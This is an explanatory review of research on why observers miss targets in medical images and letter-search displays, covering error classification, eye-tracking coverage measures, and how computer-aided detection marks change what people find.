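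The rule also assumes that a reader first finds a spot and then recognises it. Kundel and Nodine later proposed that experts often form an impression of the whole image at first glance and search afterwards. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe review, radiologists who saw mammograms for a quarter of a second to two seconds could tell normal from abnormal ones better than chance, but could not locate the abnormality. A reader who never fixates a tumour may therefore have had some evidence of it.

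### Shares of each error in X-rays, CT scans and letter displays

Even if the rule were reliable, the 1978 percentages would not carry over to other tasks. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, which puts the time limit at about half a second, researchers traditionally thought the three errors were about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. Later studies differ a great deal, partly because of their settings and partly because of the images.

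Lung CT seems to produce more search errors than chest X-rays. A CT scan contains many more images, so there are more places to overlook, but ribs and blood vessels don't overlap the nodules, so a nodule is easier to identify once the reader has found it. In a conference abstract, Drew, Vo and colleagues reported few decision errors in lung CT and many nodules that radiologists never fixated. They thought the low rate of decision errors might mean that the nodules they had inserted were easy to identify. They also suggested that readers who pause on one slice while scrolling through the stack may overestimate how much of that slice they have searched.

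How people scroll may also matter. Wu and Wolfe divide radiologists into "drillers," who keep their eyes on one part of the lung and scroll quickly through the slices, and "scanners," who look widely across each slice and scroll slowly. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* puts the share of search errors at 60 percent for scanners and 30 percent for drillers. Both groups had the same task, so a single percentage for lung CT would hide this difference.

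Rubin, Roos and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, had 13 radiologists read 40 CT scans with artificial nodules 5 millimetres across. The researchers defined a volume around each reader's gaze and counted the nodules inside it. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, one reader had 100 of the 157 nodules inside this volume and accepted 47 of them, while another had 124 and accepted 103. If neither reported any nodules outside the volume, the first reader missed 110 nodules, and 57 of these misses (52 percent) were search errors. The second reader missed 54, and 33 (61 percent) were search errors. The second reader had fewer search errors, but they made up a larger share of the misses because this reader failed to accept only 21 nodules inside the volume, compared with 53 for the first. A large share of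 search errors therefore suggests careless search only if the number of misses is also large.

Their results also suggest a less arbitrary way to set the region. In 990 of 992 correct detections, the nearest point of gaze was within 50 pixels of the nodule. A researcher could choose the smallest region that includes nearly all the targets people find and apply it to the ones they miss. This region would still be too large for the faintest targets if most of the detected ones were easy.

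The shares of each error type also depend on the target, even within one kind of image. In breast tomosynthesis, another technique that produces a stack of X-ray slices, search and recognition errors were about equally common for microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), but recognition errors predominated for masses. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports both findings, along with a study of virtual flights through the colon. Most misses in that study were recognition errors and search errors were almost absent, because the image comes to the viewer and there are few places to overlook.

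Other studies have looked at people who find one target and then miss a second, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. One study of chest X-rays classed 58 percent of these misses as decision errors and 35 percent as recognition errors, with very few search errors. Cain and others had non-experts search for low-contrast Ts among Ls and found that search errors were the largest group, at 38 percent, while recognition and decision errors together made up only 20 percent. They put another 24 percent in a new category for misses that occur because remembering the first target uses up mental resources. Wu and Wolfe, who review both studies, conclude that such misses have no single cause.

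These differences matter when results from letter displays are applied to medical or aerial images. A cue that directs the eyes can prevent only search errors, which are apparently common in faint letter displays but may be rare in chest X-rays.

### A yellow box around every letter

*Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025) used a letter search to study how cues reduce misses. The same researchers' earlier online study had shown people every display twice to find out whether misses were random. If a person misses 20 percent of the targets on each showing and the misses are random, she should miss only 4 percent of them both times. If something about certain displays always makes her miss the target, she should miss the same 20 percent twice. Misses were mostly random for clear letters and a mixture of the two kinds for faint letters.

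In the online study, highlighting the positions of all the letters reduced misses, mainly the repeated ones, but slowed people down. Two other aids didn't help: a yellow dot that drew attention to random positions for half a second, and a window that moved across the display in a spiral.

The researchers then used eye tracking to test two explanations for why the highlighting worked. The boxes might have drawn people's eyes to letters they would otherwise have skipped, or helped them process letters they were already looking at. If the boxes guided the eyes, people should make fewer search errors, and most of the remaining misses should be recognition errors. If the boxes improved processing, people should make fewer recognition errors, but their eyes should come no closer to the targets they missed.

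Each display had 24 letters on a noisy grey background, and half of the displays contained a T among the Ls. The letters could be rotated, and each was just under 1° tall. The target's contrast, meaning how far its grey level was from the background average, was 15, 45, 75 or 105 on a scale from 0 to 255. On cued trials, a yellow square 1.7° wide surrounded every letter, showing where the letters were but not which one was the T. People had up to 20 seconds to search. They could reverse an answer within a second if they had pressed the wrong button, which removed slips of the kind Fleck and Mitroff had found.

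### Measuring distance instead of sorting by a fixed circle

The 1978 rule did not suit these displays, because no single circle works for both bold and faint letters. A person who fixates 2° from a bold T may well identify it, but might not see a faint T at the same distance. A circle of 2.8° would count both as fixated, so a miss of the faint T would be wrongly classed as a recognition error. A much smaller circle would suit the faint T but would misclassify some misses of the bold T as search errors. The time limit also helped little, because people almost never looked at a target for long and then rejected it.

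Li and colleagues therefore measured how close people's nearest fixation came to targets they missed, and compared this with targets they found. For each hit, they took the closest of the last five fixations, because people sometimes look at the target and then move their eyes away while pressing the button. Most of these fixations were within 2° of the target, and almost all were within 4°. If the closest fixation on a miss was as near as it usually is on hits, the person probably looked at the target and failed to recognise it. If it was much farther away, they probably never looked at the target.

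A weakness of this measure is that the closest of many fixations tends to be nearer to any given point than the closest of a few. If fixations fall at random on an area A, the average distance from a point to the nearest of n fixations is about half the square root of A/n. For a display about 27° square, this gives 4.3° with 10 fixations and 3.1° with 20. A cue that only made people search longer would therefore also bring the closest fixation nearer to the target, so the distances need to be read together with the number of fixations.

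### Two experiments with and without the boxes

In the first experiment, 20 psychology students at the University of Manchester each saw 384 displays twice (768 trials). Boxes appeared on only one of the two showings, the first for half of the displays and the second for the other half. The second experiment tested 20 more students on 288 displays, each shown twice, and left out the boldest targets. Half of these displays never had boxes, and the other half had them only on the second showing. A quarter of the trials therefore had boxes, as in the online study, and the displays without them showed how much people improve just from seeing a display again. The researchers excluded two students for poor performance.

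| Target contrast | Misses with boxes | Response time and number of fixations with boxes | Fixation duration with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (faintest) | Fewer in both experiments | No reliable change | Shorter in both |
| 45 | No reliable change | Higher in the second experiment only | Shorter in both |
| 75 | No reliable change | Higher in the second experiment only | Shorter in both |
| 105 (first experiment only) | No reliable change | No reliable change | Shorter |

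For the faintest targets, the reduction in misses was large compared with its variation between people. In the first experiment, the average reduction was 1.1 times its standard deviation across people when the boxes appeared on the second showing and 1.3 times when they appeared on the first. In the second experiment, it was 1.8 times. Misses did not fall reliably when people saw a display twice without boxes, so practice does not explain the benefit. People already missed far fewer of the bolder targets, which left little room for improvement.

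At every contrast, without the boxes, people's closest fixation to a missed target was usually farther away than their fixations on the targets they found. This suggests they mostly missed targets they had never looked at. With the boxes, the closest fixation to a missed faint target was about as near as it was for a hit. The boxes had apparently brought people's eyes to the faint targets, and the remaining misses were mostly recognition errors. In the first experiment, misses of bolder targets were still search errors with the boxes.

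The Ls are a second and perhaps better test, because people have no reason to return to an L after finding it. Without boxes, people's eyes came closer to Ls as their contrast fell, as expected if faint letters need a closer look. But the distance grew again for the faintest Ls, which suggests that people skipped them. With boxes, the distance kept shrinking down to the faintest Ls.

The number of fixations on displays with faint targets did not change reliably, so a longer search probably does not explain the shorter distances. This evidence is indirect because Li and colleagues counted fixations only for displays that people answered correctly both times, whereas the distances come from misses. In the second experiment, the boxes also brought the eyes closer to missed targets with a contrast of 75. People made more fixations on these displays when they had boxes, so the extra fixations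 could explain part of that shift.

Fixations were shorter with boxes at every contrast, which suggests that the boxes made letters somewhat easier to process. A box removes doubt about where a letter is and lets the eyes land closer to its centre. Li and colleagues accept easier processing as a secondary benefit, but think the boxes helped mainly by directing the eyes better. The distances and the skipped Ls support this view. But the two benefits are hard to separate, since a person who lands closer to a faint letter will usually also see it better.

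### What the boxes could not prevent

Li and colleagues estimated that, even with boxes, people in the first experiment would consistently miss the target in about 4 percent of the displays. Looking at a place once may not be enough to find a target there. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Wu and Wolfe, in which people whose eyes were very close to the target fixated it next only about half of the time. They usually found it later, when their eyes returned to the area, and Li and colleagues saw the same pattern.

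A recognition error can therefore result from stopping too soon. If a searcher has a 50 percent chance of noticing a faint T each time her eyes pass near it, and the passes are independent, she will miss it half the time after one pass and a quarter of the time after two. Under the 1978 rule, both kinds of miss would probably count as recognition errors, though a higher quitting threshold would have prevented some of them. This weakens the neat pairing of search errors with early stopping and of misses of inspected targets with a strict criterion.

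In the second experiment, the boxes also slowed people down when the target was easier to find. They drew people's eyes to faint Ls as well as faint Ts, and checking the Ls took time without turning up a target. The boxes caused no reliable slowdown in the first experiment, where half of the trials had them. Li and colleagues suggest that the boxes may have been less novel there.

People's effort may also affect the results. Online participants in the earlier study had a lower d', took longer to find targets and answered "absent" sooner than the students in the laboratory. The students had an experimenter in the room, more breaks and more frequent feedback, and the letters on their screens were larger and farther apart. The boxes slowed the online participants on displays with and without a target, so the small delay in the laboratory may not hold for people who search alone and in a hurry.

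These experiments show that marks can lead people to inspect more places when they cover every place where a target could be. The boxes made the faint letters stand out, and people then checked them. Marks on suspects alone may not have this effect, because they don't make the unmarked places more noticeable. The analyst's two boxes, for example, give her no reason to look under the trees.

Marking every candidate was easy in the experiments because the computer had placed the letters. Detection software would first have to find the candidates in the image, and a program that missed the vehicle under the trees might also fail to mark the dark shape there as worth checking. The designer could make the program mark weaker candidates, but the analyst would then have to inspect more empty boxes. The letter displays never had more than 24 boxes, while an aerial image of a town might need hundreds.

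## Mammogram and CT studies that measure how much of an image was searched

Researchers classify a miss by drawing a circle around the target, which they can't do when an image has no target. The analyst still has to decide when she has searched such an image enough. Researchers describe these searches by coverage, or how much of the image she searched. Coverage also lets them ask whether people miss targets because they leave too much of the image unsearched.

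### From a gaze recording to a percentage

The calculation usually has five steps:

1. Clean the gaze record by removing blinks and any stretch in which the tracker lost the eye.
2. Find the fixations. Software typically marks a saccade wherever the eye turns faster than 30° or 40° per second and treats the pauses in between as fixations.
3. Draw a disc the size of the useful field of view around each fixation.
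4. Merge the discs, so that a place under several of them counts only once.
5. Divide the merged area by the area that could hold a target, leaving out any part of a disc that lies outside it.

With D1 to Dn for the discs and T for the area that could hold a target, the formula is

coverage = area of [(D1 ∪ D2 ∪ … ∪ Dn) ∩ T] / area of T

where ∪ merges the discs and ∩ keeps only the part inside T.

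Every step in measuring coverage can change the result. A fixation that the tracker fails to record leaves no disc, so missing data lower the measured coverage. Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, discarded seven of their 24 participants because the recordings were poor or incomplete. The result also depends on whether the area covered is divided by the area of the breast or of the whole image. The mammograms in that study measured 17.3° by 21.3°, or 368 square degrees. If the breast filled 200 square degrees and a reader's discs covered 150 of them, she would have searched 75 percent of the breast but only 41 percent of the image.

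The size of the disc usually matters most. If a target could be anywhere in a square image 16.5° wide, the area to search is 272 square degrees. A disc 2.1° across covers about 1.3 percent of that area, and a disc 5° across covers about 7.2 percent. If 30 fixations fell at random, all 30 of the larger discs would miss any given place with a probability of 0.928 to the power of 30, or about 11 percent, so coverage would be about 89 percent. With the smaller disc, coverage would be about 32 percent.

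| Size of disc | Coverage after one fixation | Coverage after 30 random fixations |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1° across | 1.3% | 32% |
| 5° across | 7.2% | 89% |
| 10° across | 29% | Over 99% |

These figures don't subtract the parts of discs that extend past the image edge. Subtracting them would lower the larger values most. Real fixations also cluster, so their discs overlap. With 5° discs, two fixations 1° apart cover 9 percent of this image, although the areas of the two discs add up to 14 percent.

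The last row is there because some researchers use "5°" for the diameter of the disc and others for its radius, which makes the area four times as large. Two studies that both assume a 5° field may therefore report very different coverage for similar eye movements.

### How researchers choose the size of the disc

Many researchers take the size of the disc from earlier work. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, a study of interruptions during the reading of chest CT scans, gives 5° as the usual estimate of the diameter for flat medical images. The study used 2.5° because the area seen per fixation shrinks as images become more complex, nobody knew whether scrolling through depth changes it, and novices may take in less per fixation than experts. These are sensible reasons for a smaller disc, but they don't determine how small it should be.

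Klein (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Search Errors in 3D Volumetric Images*, instead measured the field for the task at hand, with six undergraduates. Participants kept their eyes on a cross while a marker indicated a location 1°, 4° or 7° away. An image of mammogram-like noise then appeared for a quarter of a second, and they judged whether there was a target at the marked location, as there was half of the time. Klein fitted curves to the answers and defined the field's radius as the distance at which a participant would be right 82 percent of the time.

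The targets were a sharp dot about 0.1° across and a much larger blurred blob with the same peak contrast. Accuracy fell far more steeply with distance from the point of gaze for the dot, because peripheral vision loses fine detail first. The same person therefore has a smaller useful field when searching for dots than for blobs, even on the same background. A disc sized for blobs would overstate how much of the image she had searched for dots.

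Participants did not seem to know this. Klein had them look straight at a target and move a marker to the distance at which they thought they would still detect it with, say, 70 percent accuracy. On average, they placed the marker about equally far out for the dot and the blob. When they could move the target itself into the periphery and see how it looked there, they placed the blob about 1° farther out than the dot, but this difference was not reliable with six people.

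Readers also seem to detect faint targets within a smaller area around their gaze. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* (Ba, Shams and colleagues, 2020) tested 20 readers, most of them radiology residents, on finding artificial lesions in CT scans of the liver. The lesions were either 50 or 30 Hounsfield units darker than the surrounding liver, on the CT scale for how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. Over 70 percent of the eye movements that led to a detection started within 5° of the lesion when it was 50 units darker, compared with over 87 percent when it was 30 units darker.

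Ba and colleagues cite these figures to support a coverage disc 5° across. Such a disc reaches only 2.5° from the point of gaze, but the eye movements to lesions could start up to 5° away. The figures would support a larger disc if each of these movements meant that the reader had already noticed the lesion, but she might have moved her eyes there because it was a sensible place to look next.

Clutter probably shrinks the useful field too. *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* (2026) tested six people on artificial breast images with either 25 or 50 percent dense tissue. In the denser images, they made more fixations and took longer to first look at the lesion. A smaller useful field would produce both results, but so could other difficulties, such as having more suspicious spots to check. If the field does shrink, using a single disc size would make dense breasts look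 more thoroughly searched than they were.

### Coverage and missed masses in mammograms

Wolfe and colleagues recorded their readers in a darkened space at the 2019 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The 17 people with usable recordings included six specialists in mammography and seven residents. Each viewed 80 single-breast mammograms, 60 with one cancerous mass and 20 normal. They clicked on the mass, or pressed a button if they thought there was none, and the first click ended the trial. They received no feedback until the end.

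The readers clicked on only about 60 percent of the masses, and they clicked on something in about half of the normal images. The specialists were no more accurate than the residents, though the groups were small. Image difficulty seemed to matter more than who was reading. People answered quickly and correctly on some images and slowly and wrongly on others, but fast readers were about as accurate as slow ones.

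Before estimating how much the readers had looked at, Wolfe and colleagues questioned the disc used to represent the useful field. They distinguish the area where a person could recognise a target if she attended to it, the area where she does attend to things during a fixation, and the area to which her eyes are likely to move next. Most measurements of the useful field, including Klein's, come from experiments in which people are told where to attend, so they cover only the first area. In a real search, the reader doesn't know where the mass is and may attend to something else 2° away from it.

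The recordings suggest that this happens often. If readers processed everything inside a disc, their eyes should go to a mass soon after it falls within the disc. But when readers were looking 2° from a mass they had not yet visited, their next eye movement went to it only about 30 percent of the time. Readers might have noticed the mass too late to redirect that movement, so Wolfe and colleagues also counted the next three. Even on trials where readers eventually clicked on the mass, the chance that any of the three reached it from 2° to 3° away was only about 60 percent. Longer fixations, if anything, made the next movement less likely to go to the mass.

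Wolfe and colleagues therefore replaced the disc with a probability that depends on distance. They took the observed chance that the next eye movement goes to the target and subtracted the chance of landing there by luck. To estimate luck, they paired every fixation with a location drawn at random from the 60 mass locations and counted how often the next fixation landed there. The resulting probability of seeing a target is about 0.25 at the point of gaze and falls to 0.05 at a distance of about 10°. If p1 to pn are the probabilities that n fixations give to the same place, the chance that the reader saw that place is

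1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pn)

If each fixation close to a spot has a 25 percent chance of covering it, five fixations give the spot a 76 percent chance of being covered (1 minus 0.75 to the power of 5). Averaging these chances over the breast gives a coverage figure in which a place can count as partly searched.

The formula treats fixations as independent, which Wolfe and colleagues call a probable over-simplification. A reader who overlooks a faint mass because it blends into the tissue may well overlook it on the next pass for the same reason. The formula also gives generous estimates for places far from the gaze. Ten fixations that all land 10° away from a spot give it a 40 percent chance of having been seen.

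On this measure, readers covered the least of the image when they found the mass, as expected when a search succeeds. When they missed the mass and called the image normal, they covered about as much as they did on images that were normal. Coverage on these misses did not depend on whether the reader's eyes had come within 1.5° of the mass. Readers covered somewhat less when they missed the mass and clicked on a false target, probably because the click ended the trial.

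Because the result could depend on the generous formula, Wolfe and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other fields. One had a radius of 5° and a flat 70 percent chance of the reader seeing anything inside it. The other had a radius of 2°, and the reader saw everything inside it. Coverage was much lower with the small field, but the differences between kinds of trial stayed the same.

### Does equal coverage rule out unsearched areas?

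Evidence is mixed on whether people miss targets because they leave part of the image unsearched. Li and colleagues' letter searches fit this explanation, because most missed letters were farther from the nearest fixation than the letters people found. The mammogram result seems to contradict it, and Wolfe and colleagues conclude that misses may have more to do with how people use their attention than with how they use their eyes.

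A reader who has not noticed a mass has no reason to search the image differently from a normal one. Suppose every reader stops after covering 75 percent of the breast, and the chance of finding a mass equals the coverage. Readers will then miss a quarter of the masses because they did not search enough, but their coverage will be 75 percent both on those images and on normal ones.

Average coverage would differ between misses and normal images only if some searches were much shorter than others. If half of the searches stopped at 60 percent coverage and half at 90 percent, most misses would come from the shorter searches, and average coverage would be 66 percent on misses and 75 percent on normal images. The mammogram readers showed no such gap, so unusually hasty searches probably did not cause most of their misses. The comparison cannot show whether their ordinary searches were too short.

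Total coverage also doesn't show which areas went unsearched. In 34 percent of all misses, the reader's eyes never came within 1.5° of the mass. Many of these readers may have searched a normal amount of tissue but not the part that held the mass. Wolfe and colleagues show six such misses. In three, even their probabilistic measure put the chance of having seen the mass near 100 percent, so attention probably explains these misses better than coverage does. In the other three, the chance was clearly lower, and these look like ordinary gaps in the search.

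The setting may also have encouraged thorough searches. Three in four images contained a mass, compared with three to five in a thousand in breast screening, and the readers knew that masses were common. Wolfe and colleagues accept that people tend to stop sooner when most images are normal, so the result might not hold when masses are as rare as they are in screening.

### Coverage in stacks of slices

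When a reader scrolls through a stack of slices, the researcher has to record both eye position and which slice was on the screen. In the simplest extension of the method, the researcher places a disc at each fixation on every slice the reader sees during it. Coverage is the volume under the discs divided by the volume of the lung or liver.

A breast scan of 50 to 90 slices is far too large to search the way people search a flat image. Klein estimates that a radiologist who spends two to three minutes on such a scan can make at most about 14 fixations per slice. That estimate assumes a long reading time, few slices and short fixations. A two-minute reading of 90 slices with 350-millisecond fixations allows about four per slice.

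In a 2013 study of lung CT, Drew and others were the first to divide radiologists into drillers and scanners. They sorted readers with an eye movement index that adds the average length of a reader's saccades to the rate at which their gaze crosses from one quarter of the image to another. According to Ba and colleagues, the drillers found more nodules and covered more of the lung.

The way coverage works in a stack partly explains this advantage. A driller who scrolls through 20 slices in a second without moving her eyes places a disc on all 20, while a scanner who makes three fixations on one slice in that second places three discs, which may overlap. Each of the driller's discs counts as much as the scanner's, even though she saw each slice for only 50 milliseconds. Equal weighting may be reasonable, since nodules seem to pop in and out of view during fast scrolling while blood vessels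 continue from slice to slice. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* suggests that drillers find nodules partly through this movement.

Among missed nodules, the share never fixated was half as large for drillers as for scanners, but drillers made more recognition errors. They seem to have gained coverage and lost some accuracy in recognition, though they still performed better overall. Drillers also tended to read more CT scans per week, so practice might account for part of their advantage.

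The division into drillers and scanners does not always separate good readers from poor ones. Ba and colleagues inserted one to five artificial lesions into each liver scan and counted each reader's courses, or stretches of scrolling in one direction. Scrolling down, going back a few slices and then continuing to the end counts as three courses. Readers with many courses covered more of the liver, took longer and made fewer search errors. They also found more lesions when the lesions were faint. The eye movement index predicted none of these outcomes. When the lesions became fainter, seven of the 20 readers crossed the median of the index, while only one crossed the median number of courses.

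The study can't separate the benefit of repeated scrolling from that of a longer search, because readers chose their own way of scrolling and those who made more courses also spent more time on the scan. It therefore doesn't show that advising radiologists to scroll back and forth more often would help.

Ba and colleagues also used different fields for different measures. They measured coverage with a disc 5° across, but counted a missed lesion as a search error unless it lay within a disc 2° across. A lesion 1.5° from the nearest point of gaze would therefore count as never fixated, even though it was in a part of the liver that the reader had covered.

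Readers with low coverage may miss fewer targets than their coverage implies. According to *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT*, the radiologists in the 2015 lung study by Rubin and others covered only 26 percent of the lung but fixated about 75 percent of the nodules. Random fixations with the same coverage would have reached about a quarter of them. The nodules must have attracted the readers' eyes from outside the assumed field, or the readers must have known where nodules are likely to be. A target too small to attract the eyes would have to fall within the area that a driller or scanner covers.

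### Stopping early in a volume

Lago, Jonnalagada and colleagues (2021) compared searches of flat images and three-dimensional stacks in *Under-exploration of Three-Dimensional Images Leads to Search Errors for Small Salient Targets*. As Klein describes their results, people easily found a small, bright target in flat images but often missed it in stacks, mostly because they never looked at it. They did not have this problem with a larger target that was visible farther from where they were looking. People covered about twice as large a share of the flat images as of the stacks, but when asked how much they had searched, they gave similar answers for both. Radiologists who searched simulated breast scans showed the same pattern of misses.

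Making people search longer reduced misses in image stacks, but forced delays did not help in simulated baggage searches with rare targets. A stack may leave people with more unsearched places to visit in the extra time, and they have to scroll deliberately to reach them.

In UC Santa Barbara's *Three-Dimensional Disadvantage*, Miguel Eckstein, who led the work, suggests that people may stop so soon because of the time it would take to inspect every spot on every image and their habit of keeping their eyes on one spot while flipping through the slices. Klein, his doctoral student, tested a more specific explanation, that people may keep track of how much of the flat picture on the screen they have looked at and pay little attention to depth.

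Suppose a stack has 100 slices, each 22.8° by 18.2°, the size Klein used. Twelve fixations on different slices, with 5° discs that do not overlap, cover 57 percent of the picture plane if depth is ignored, but about 0.6 percent of the volume. Someone who went by the first number would think she had searched more than half the stack.

The same six undergraduates searched 200 flat images and 200 stacks for the dot or the blob without a time limit. Half of the images and stacks contained a target. The hit rate for the dot was 33 percentage points lower in the stacks, and the share of dots that people missed without looking near them rose by 36 points. The blob's hit rate did not fall reliably. Before they answered that there was no dot, participants spent 63 seconds longer on a stack than on a flat image and made 111 more fixations, or about one for each slice.

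Klein then calculated coverage both as the usual share of the volume and as the share of a single slice that the discs covered when all fixations in the stack were projected onto it. The radius of the discs was the distance at which each participant had judged that they would detect a peripheral target 82 percent of the time. Most coverage measures use what people can see, so a field based on what they think they can see is new. It also fits the question better, because people can only stop on the basis of what they believe they have searched.

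With this perceived field, people covered about as much of the projected slice as they had of the flat images, but a much smaller share of the volume. The ratio of flat-image coverage to projected coverage was 0.92 for the dot and 1.11 for the blob. Most of the 111 extra fixations for the dot must therefore have landed on areas that participants had already looked at on other slices.

With the perceived field, the share of the stacks' volume that people covered was nearly the same for the blob and the dot (a ratio of 1.03). With the field that Klein had measured from their actual detection, coverage was 44 percentage points higher for the blob. One would expect this if people stop after the same amount of search for either target but underestimate how far away they can see the blob.

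These ratios are weaker evidence than they look. The 95 percent interval around 1.03 runs from 0.69 to 1.44, so one target could have received up to about 45 percent more coverage than the other. For the blob, coverage differed by about 7 percentage points between the flat images and the projected slices, a statistically reliable difference that an exact stopping rule would not produce. Projected coverage also approaches 100 percent after enough fixations, whatever made the person stop, and with the blob's measured field, coverage of the flat images was already close to 100 percent. Klein did not vary how much of the plane people had covered to test whether that changed when they stopped, so a rule based on elapsed time could explain many of the same results.

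## Letter-search experiments with simulated detection marks

Li and colleagues drew their yellow boxes around every letter, but detection software marks only the places it classes as suspicious and leaves some targets unmarked. In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) studied what happens to unmarked targets. In two experiments, they recorded the eye movements of 47 non-experts searching for a T among Ls on a noisy background. They simulated the aid by marking 75 percent of the Ts and 10 percent of the Ls, and compared searches with and without the marks.

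### Finding the marked letters and missing the others

In the first experiment, with 23 people, the hard part was finding the letters in the noise. Without marks, people found 81 percent of the Ts. With marks, they found 97 percent of the marked Ts but only 56 percent of the unmarked ones.

The aid still helped overall because it marked three quarters of the Ts. People who used it found about 87 percent of all Ts (0.75 × 97 + 0.25 × 56). If their hit rates for marked and unmarked Ts stayed the same, the aid would have to mark at least 61 percent of the Ts for them to do as well as people who searched without it. But the rates would probably change, since people might rely less on an aid that they often caught missing targets.

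A real aid might also help less than this one did. The experimenters chose which Ts to leave unmarked, but software probably tends to miss the same faint targets that people miss, so it would often mark targets that people would have found anyway.

It makes sense to check the marked letters first and then continue to the others. Half of the displays contained a T. If a person checks every marked letter, recognises any T she looks at and finds only Ls, the chance that a T remains is 0.125/0.625, or 20 percent. People who always stopped at that point would have missed every unmarked T. Participants found more than half of them, so they usually went on to other letters, though less successfully than people who had no marks.

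The boxes around every letter did not create this problem because they gave no hint about which letter was the T, whereas marks on only some letters give people a reason to doubt that an unmarked letter is the T. *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing* (Hulleman, Li and Wolfe, 2025), an abstract on the same two experiments, reports that the boxes changed neither accuracy nor response time on displays without a T.

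### How people spent their time

Response times in the first experiment did not differ with and without the marks, so hurrying does not explain why people missed more of the unmarked Ts. The marks seem to have changed how people used their search time.

Drew and colleagues also calculated coverage with two assumed useful fields of view:

| Assumed field | Coverage with marks | Coverage without marks |
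|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 40.5% | 42.4% |
| Larger | 59.7% | 59.8% |

Even if the 1.9-point difference for the smaller field is real, it is far too small to explain the misses. If the chance of finding an unmarked T fell in proportion to coverage, the hit rate would drop from 81 to about 77 percent, but it dropped to 56 percent. Total coverage could therefore account for about four of the 25 points.

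The larger field makes it look even less likely that people skipped large regions. If fixations fell at random and the marks only made them fewer, the drop in coverage from 42.4 to 40.5 percent with the smaller field would correspond to about 6 percent fewer fixations. The same reduction should have lowered coverage with the larger field from 59.8 to 57.6 percent, but it was 59.7 percent. The fixations may instead have been closer together when there were marks, for example because people looked at a marked letter several times. Small discs half a degree apart cover noticeably less than small discs farther apart, but for large discs the difference is slight. Random variation could also produce this pattern.

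It is also unclear how reliable the 1.9-point difference is. Drew and colleagues appear to have tested it across trials instead of across observers, and the t values in their abstract and main text do not seem to match. A test across trials can show whether the difference would probably recur if the same people searched more displays, but not whether other people would behave the same way. Two of the 23 observers could produce a reliable difference across trials by searching unusually little of the display when they had marks, even if the other 21 had not changed. It would be safer to calculate one difference per person and test whether those differences are reliably below zero.

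The marks may still have changed where people looked, which total coverage does not show. A better test would compare coverage of the areas around unmarked targets with and without the aid, because only a drop there would show that the marks had kept people's eyes away from those targets.

### Letters that are easy to see and hard to identify

The second experiment, with 24 people, used letters that were easy to see but hard to identify, so a mark was more useful for deciding whether a letter was the T than for finding it. People covered less of the display when they had marks, as the smaller field in the first experiment had suggested. But they did not miss significantly more of the unmarked Ts than they did without an aid.

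Unsearched areas matter less when every letter is easy to see. A person who leaves a corner unsearched may miss a faint letter there, but when letters stand out, she can see from some distance whether the corner contains any and loses nothing by skipping it if it's empty. Because coverage counts empty patches of background the same as patches with letters, it can fall a good deal while she still looks at every letter that needs a closer look.

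The marks may also have interfered less with the task. People have to look at an ambiguous letter for a while to identify it, whether or not it has a mark, and they can see which letters they haven't checked yet. In the first experiment, they also had to find the letters, and those whose eyes kept returning to marked places had less time to look for other letters.

Marks may still do some harm when targets are easy to see, because a cost of a few percentage points could easily have gone undetected with 24 people. The safer conclusion is that the cost was probably much smaller than in the first experiment. The two experiments suggest that total coverage is a poor guide to how many unmarked targets people miss. Coverage hardly changed in the first experiment, where the cost was large, and fell in the second, where there was no significant cost.

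Experiments with mammograms seem to resemble the first experiment more than the second. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes Kunar's earlier studies, in which people without medical training searched mammograms for rare cancerous masses. Correct marks helped them find more masses, but misses rose sharply when the mark was in the wrong place or missing. Kunar calls this effect over-reliance, meaning that people rely on the aid instead of their own judgement. The masses in her 2022 experiments were clearly distinguishable once people looked at them, so the hard part there was also finding them.

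### Rare targets make the cost larger

In these letter searches, half of the displays contained a target, far more than in breast screening. *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) therefore repeated the comparison with rare targets, again with eye tracking. AuntMinnie's trade-press article *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes the task. The researchers created 384 images loosely modelled on mammograms. The target was a perfect T, and the distractors were Ls and imperfect Ts. Thirty students searched four blocks of images, with and without an aid, at 50 and 10 percent prevalence.

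The students were much less likely to find a target that the aid had missed, especially when targets were rare. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers suggested that people come to expect marks on targets, so they demand more evidence before accepting an unmarked item as a target.

A stricter criterion for unmarked items is partly justified. With an aid that marks 75 percent of targets, the chance that a T remains among the unmarked letters falls from 20 percent to about 3 percent (0.025/0.925) at 10 percent prevalence, so rejecting an ambiguous letter would usually be correct.

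An aid can lower the hit rate more when targets are rare even if people do not rely on it more. Suppose the lack of a mark always makes a person demand 0.4 standard deviations more evidence before reporting a target. If she would find 93 percent of the targets without the aid, this lowers her hit rate to 86 percent. If rare targets have already made her more cautious, so that she would find 69 percent without the aid, the same shift lowers her hit rate to 54 percent. The drop grows from about 7 to about 15 points, although she reacts to a missing mark in the same way, because a shift of this size moves more targets across the criterion when the hit rate is closer to 50 percent.

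Rare targets also make it difficult to measure precisely how often students miss unmarked targets. Even if a student had seen all 384 images at 10 percent prevalence, only about 38 would have contained a target. An aid that missed a quarter of them would leave fewer than ten unmarked. Missing one more of these would raise the student's miss rate by more than ten percentage points, so the result depends on averaging over many students.

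### Marks that appear only on request

If people miss unmarked targets because the marks distract them or lower their expectations, it might help to hide the marks until people ask for them. In this arrangement, often called interactive CAD, the searcher looks at the image without marks, clicks on a place that seems suspicious and then sees whether the aid has marked it.

In their second experiment, Drew and colleagues tested such an aid on 31 new students in 2020. The aid's finding appeared in a text box only after a student had selected a region, and the task was otherwise the same. The students did not miss more targets when the aid had failed to detect them. The aid gave a small but significant benefit at 10 percent prevalence and none at 50 percent.

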